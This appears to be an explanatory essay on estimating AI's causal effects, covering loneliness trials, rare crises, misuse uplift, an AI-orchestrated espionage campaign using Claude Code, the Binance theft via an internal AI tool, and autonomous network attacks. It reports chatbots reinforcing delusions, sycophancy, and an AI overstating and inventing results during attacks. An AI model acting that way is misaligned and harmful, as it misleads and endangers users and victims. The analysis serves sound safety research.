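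The details support a real social effect. The fourteen-day group reported more contact with other people, and the difference in their daily contacts grew during the study. When the researchers asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of the responses described little or no change and 41% described an improvement. In 7.7%, people described turning to others for help that AI would otherwise have given, such as asking relatives for recipes. Phone records or another measure of contact that doesn't rely on memory would strengthen the evidence.

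Because participants were randomly assigned to stop using AI, reverse causation and confounding events can't easily explain the difference between the groups. The experiment measured the effect of abstaining from AI assistants in general, so it can't show whether ChatGPT is worse than Claude or whether a new model causes more loneliness than its predecessor. In the terms used for productivity, it estimates an assistance effect with the sign reversed, not a model effect. The experiment also left out people who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, who may be the most dependent on it.

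People with older accounts benefited more from stopping AI use, but people who spent more time on AI each day did not. Those with older accounts may also differ from newer users in other ways, as the comparison of old and new Claude accounts showed.

Experiments that add AI conversations, instead of removing AI, are a useful check. In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) registered a trial that assigned French adults either to daily personal conversations with an AI for 28 days or to their usual behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that the trial included 12,365 people and that the conversations increased loneliness. This effect is in the same direction as Zhao and colleagues' result, although personal conversations are a different use of AI from looking up recipes. In a two-week student trial described by PsyPost, texting a randomly chosen fellow student reduced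 loneliness, but texting an empathetic chatbot did not.

### Why counting distressed users doesn't measure harm

A company can search its logs for people who seem suicidal or delusional. Suppose it has 10 million users and finds 20,000 of them in crisis in one month, or 0.2%. How many of those crises the assistant caused depends on how many would have happened anyway:

| Crises the same people would have had without the assistant | Crises the assistant caused |
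|---|---|
| 15,000 | 5,000 |
| 20,000 | 0 |
| 25,000 | −5,000 (it prevented some) |

These are net figures, since an assistant could cause some crises and prevent others. The log contains only the 20,000. It also omits people who stop using the assistant or never mention their crisis to it.

Even an improvement over time can't be attributed to the assistant without a comparison group. In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell among people who talked to a chatbot, but it also fell in the control group.

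It is also hard to work out how many people are affected from a rate per conversation. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), a summary of the *Who's in Charge?* study, reports that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject, had the potential to severely undermine someone's own judgment. If such conversations occurred at random, a person with 200 conversations a year would have an 18% chance of having at least one at the higher rate. But they cluster among people who repeatedly ask Claude for guidance on emotional decisions, so the share of people affected is probably much lower and the effect on each of them more serious.

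Some studies start with people who have already come to harm. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusions, including dangerous ones. Such transcripts are good evidence of how a chatbot can make a crisis worse, and a clear enough one may establish what happened in a single case. They can't show how often chatbots make a crisis worse, because the researchers selected users who were delusional.

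### When the average hides a rare harm

*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worse mental health symptoms and suicidal acts. Trials that find small average effects don't contradict that link.

Suppose an assistant makes one user in 1,000 lonelier by 3 standard deviations and doesn't affect the others. Average loneliness rises by 0.003 standard deviations, and detecting that reliably from average scores would take about 1.7 million people in each group. If the other 999 users each became 0.1 standard deviations less lonely, average loneliness would fall by 0.097 standard deviations, and the product would look beneficial even though it had severely harmed one user in 1,000.

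Counting severe cases directly is much more efficient. If one person in 1,000 would have a severe crisis without the assistant and two in 1,000 with it, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a tenth of those rates, it would need about 235,000 in each group. A trial the size of Zhao and colleagues' would have about one severe case in total on average, even at the first pair of rates.

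### Designs that could detect rare harm

AI companies have enough users for a trial of this size, and they regularly change how their models behave. When a company introduces a safety change, such as training a model to stop agreeing with delusions, it could randomly choose which users get it first. Suppose one million users get the change a month before another million, severe crises normally affect one user in 10,000 a month, and the change prevents 30% of them. The company would expect 70 cases in the first group and 100 in the second. The difference of 30 has a standard error of about 13, so it would probably be detectable. With 100,000 users in each group, the expected counts would be 7 and 10, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

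If the order in which users get a change isn't random, an analyst can still use difference-in-differences, but has to assume parallel trends. If everyone gets the change at once, there is no comparison group. According to 虎嗅网, the share of conversations with clearly sycophantic replies (ones that flatter the user or agree too readily) fell from 8% to 1% for women and from 2.6% to 0.5% for men between spring and September 2026. Anthropic thinks its work on the problem may have contributed. If the company had given the less sycophantic models to some randomly chosen users a month later than the rest, it could have checked whether the users who got them first were less likely to come to harm.

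Outside researchers could do some of this work. For METR's study of Claude Code, Anthropic chose conversations from a period that included a model release, so METR could compare usage before and after the release. A similar sample of personal conversations would be more useful for studying harm if users had received the new model in random order.

A staggered change measures only the harm that the change prevents. If both groups have the same number of crises, the assistant may be harmless, or the change may not have worked. It would be hard to justify delaying a fix that a company already knows will save lives. But many changes have uncertain benefits and reach users gradually anyway. Randomising the order needn't make the average user wait longer.

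The company should also measure crises outside the chat, for example through surveys or, with consent, hospital records. If a safety change makes the assistant less warm, people may stop confiding in it. The log would then contain fewer distressed messages even if just as many people were in distress.

Hospital records would also allow a case-control study, which epidemiologists often use for rare diseases. Researchers would take people admitted with psychosis, find similar people who had not been ill, and compare how both groups had used chatbots beforehand. Such a study needs hundreds of people instead of hundreds of thousands, because it starts with the rare cases. But the early stages of psychosis may themselves lead someone to spend all night talking to a chatbot, so researchers would have to look at use from well before the first symptoms.

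## Misuse: how much did the AI add to what the person could already do?

Some users want an assistant's help to cause harm. Misuse researchers call the assistance effect for these users "uplift". It is the change in a user's chance of success when they have the AI instead of whatever else they would have used, such as a search engine, an accomplice or another AI model.

As with ordinary work, a beginner may gain much more from the AI than an expert. But a skilled hacker's transcript will probably look more alarming than a beginner's, because someone who knows the field asks better questions and gets more usable answers.

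The transcript doesn't show what either of them could have done alone or which other tools they used. It rarely shows whether the plan worked, especially if the company banned the account partway through.

A company's records also omit the attempts it failed to notice. Suppose 100 skilled and 900 unskilled people misuse an assistant, and the company catches 10% of the skilled users and 50% of the unskilled ones. It will find 10 skilled users and 450 unskilled ones, so skilled users will be about 2% of the known cases even though they are 10% of the people misusing the assistant. If large professional operations were easier to spot than small ones, skilled users would be overrepresented instead.

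AI can also change how many people try. If 100 people attempt a crime and 5% succeed, there are 5 successful crimes. If AI raises the success rate to only 6% but increases the number of people who try to 300, there are 18.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by Claude

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of break-ins.

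Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from studying a network to attacking it. Anthropic inferred the split from the volume and timing of requests, which peaked at several operations per second.

No person works that fast, so Claude must have carried out many steps without waiting for instructions. But Claude's share of the work depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The person did about 4% of the work by time but had a much larger share of the decisions, because the attack went ahead only with their approval.

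Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. If the group did an equal amount of work that Anthropic couldn't see, by hand or with other AI models, Claude's share of the whole campaign would be about 43%, not 85%. Some of Claude's work was also useless. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made up results, so people had to check them.

Claude's causal contribution depends on what would have happened without it, so even a perfect measure of its share of the work would not capture that contribution. Suppose the group broke into five organisations and could have broken into four of them without Claude by using more staff. Claude would then have done 85% of the work but caused only one break-in, although it would also have saved the group a lot of labour. If the group couldn't have run the campaign at all without Claude, then Claude caused all five break-ins.

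In that second case, the human operators' contribution was also all five, since Claude would not have attacked anyone without them. The two contributions add up to 200%. Shares of work can't represent a result that needed both Claude and the operators, because shares always add up to 100%.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts questioned how autonomous the operation was. Outsiders can't check the 80 to 90% figure because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records. The requests came so fast that Claude very likely did a lot by itself, but the human approvals are a good reason to be careful with the word "autonomous". Settling that dispute wouldn't show how much uplift Claude gave the attackers, because an AI can do nearly all of a job that its user could have done without it.

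This campaign is weak evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that less experienced groups with fewer resources could now carry out large attacks of this kind, since Anthropic describes the operators as well-resourced and professional. The conclusion may well be true anyway, particularly with today's much stronger models.

### The Binance theft

The attackers in the espionage case brought the AI themselves, but the North Korean hackers who stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used one of Binance's internal AI tools. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Binance's investigation described an attack in several stages that began in June and involved a sham job interview. On 20 October, the attackers used the AI tool to help them reach two more engineers' computers.

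People disagreed about how much AI contributed to the hack. Landymore (2026), in *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blamed employees who let AI write their code. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, as saying that AI is "making hacking so much easier now". Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool was the only new element. He argued that the other steps were all familiar and that "none of it required a model".

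Segal's argument is stronger than Zhao's because it addresses the individual steps of this attack, while Zhao's is about hacking in general. (Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has an interest in how people understand the theft.) But a step that doesn't require AI may still be cheaper or more convincing with it, and Segal points out that nobody has published details of how the fake employer presented itself.

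The AI tool's contribution could also have been large even if it helped with only one step. Suppose the theft depended on reaching those two computers, and everything else was certain to work. If the attackers had a 90% chance of reaching them some other way, the tool raised their chance of success by 10 percentage points. If they had a 20% chance, the tool raised it by 80 points. To choose between these figures, we would need to know what other access the attackers had on 20 October.

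Limits on public chatbots would not have taken this tool away from the attackers. Measuring its effect would mean comparing Binance with and without the tool, not the attackers with and without an assistant.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can't ask volunteers to commit a crime, but they can randomly choose who gets AI for legal tasks that require similar skills. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without a teacher on five biology tasks that together model the production of a virus.

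The researchers gave 77 participants internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
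| Completed all three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The main result shows no benefit from AI, but only nine people completed the core tasks. The data are consistent with any effect between AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters and multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size expecting completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The rates they found were lower, and at such rates a trial of this size would detect a rise from 6.6% to about 12% only 36% of the time.

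The secondary results lean toward a modest benefit:

- Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier.
- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- An analysis that pooled the tasks, which the researchers added afterwards, put success on a typical task at 1.4 times the rate without AI, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

None of these results is as strong as it looks. The 22 steps aren't separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. The p-values in the table come from one-sided tests, which count only an advantage for AI. Two-sided tests would roughly double the two p-values for growing cells. The last row also leaves out people who attended too few sessions, which can make randomised groups differ, although almost equal numbers dropped out of each group (13 and 12).

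The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large uplift for novices using those models, but weak evidence that there was no uplift at all.

AI seems to help novices more with written problems than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Handling cells may be easier to learn by watching than by reading instructions.

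The trial included no experts, so its result can't be extended to them. Experts might gain less from AI than novices because they already know most of what a model could tell them, or more because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices' difficulty with both is one reason AI helped them so little.

The result of the trial by Hong and colleagues can't be extended to today's models either, because the participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. They warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial also doesn't show whether anyone could complete a whole project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials and let people do the tasks separately.

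The trial compared people who had AI with people who had none, but almost anyone can now use some AI model. A company deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what it would add to the ones people already have. That is a model effect, and it could be much smaller than the effect measured in the trial. Because the researchers recruited and paid people to do the tasks, they also couldn't measure whether AI leads more people to attempt something harmful.

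### Tests with no human operator

Researchers can avoid the question of the user's skill by giving a model a goal and no human help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

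| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. No operator guided the attacks and every model faced the same network, so the newer models' better results can't be due to a skilled user or an easier task. The institute notes, however, that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

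Twelve successes in a row show that GPT-6.2 Astra can beat this network reliably. If its true success rate were 78%, it would win twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably higher. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so they don't show how often the model would succeed on others.

A test like this measures the model's performance alone, so estimating uplift also requires knowing what an attacker could do without the model. Without it, a beginner would have almost no chance against Zero Energy. With the same unrestricted model, the beginner could in principle copy the institute's set-up, and the uplift on this network would be close to 100 percentage points. A professional team that could break in anyway would mainly save time and money. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the institute did not measure how much the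 models could help a human attacker.

The conditions of the test also leave a lot unknown about real attacks:

- **Safeguards.** The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI offers a version with fewer restrictions only to approved security users. How often a criminal could get past the safeguards on the public version is a separate question.
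- **Defenders.** The network had automated protection but no security team. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took more than 15 hours, and a real team might have noticed it in that time.
- **Starting access.** A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, so the test can't show how well they get in from outside.

Suppose a model gets into a real network from outside 30% of the time, then avoids detection 50% of the time, and always reaches its goal after that. Its overall success rate would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 15%. These figures are invented, but they show how a model could succeed every time in a test of the last stage and still fail in most real attacks. The institute plans to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network.

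Real attackers may also have advantages that the models lacked, such as a larger budget for each attempt, better software around the model, or a person who steps in when it gets stuck. Thesis9 reports that the institute therefore calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for what the models can do on a network like Zero Energy, but the results don't set a minimum success rate for attacks on companies whose defenders are watching.
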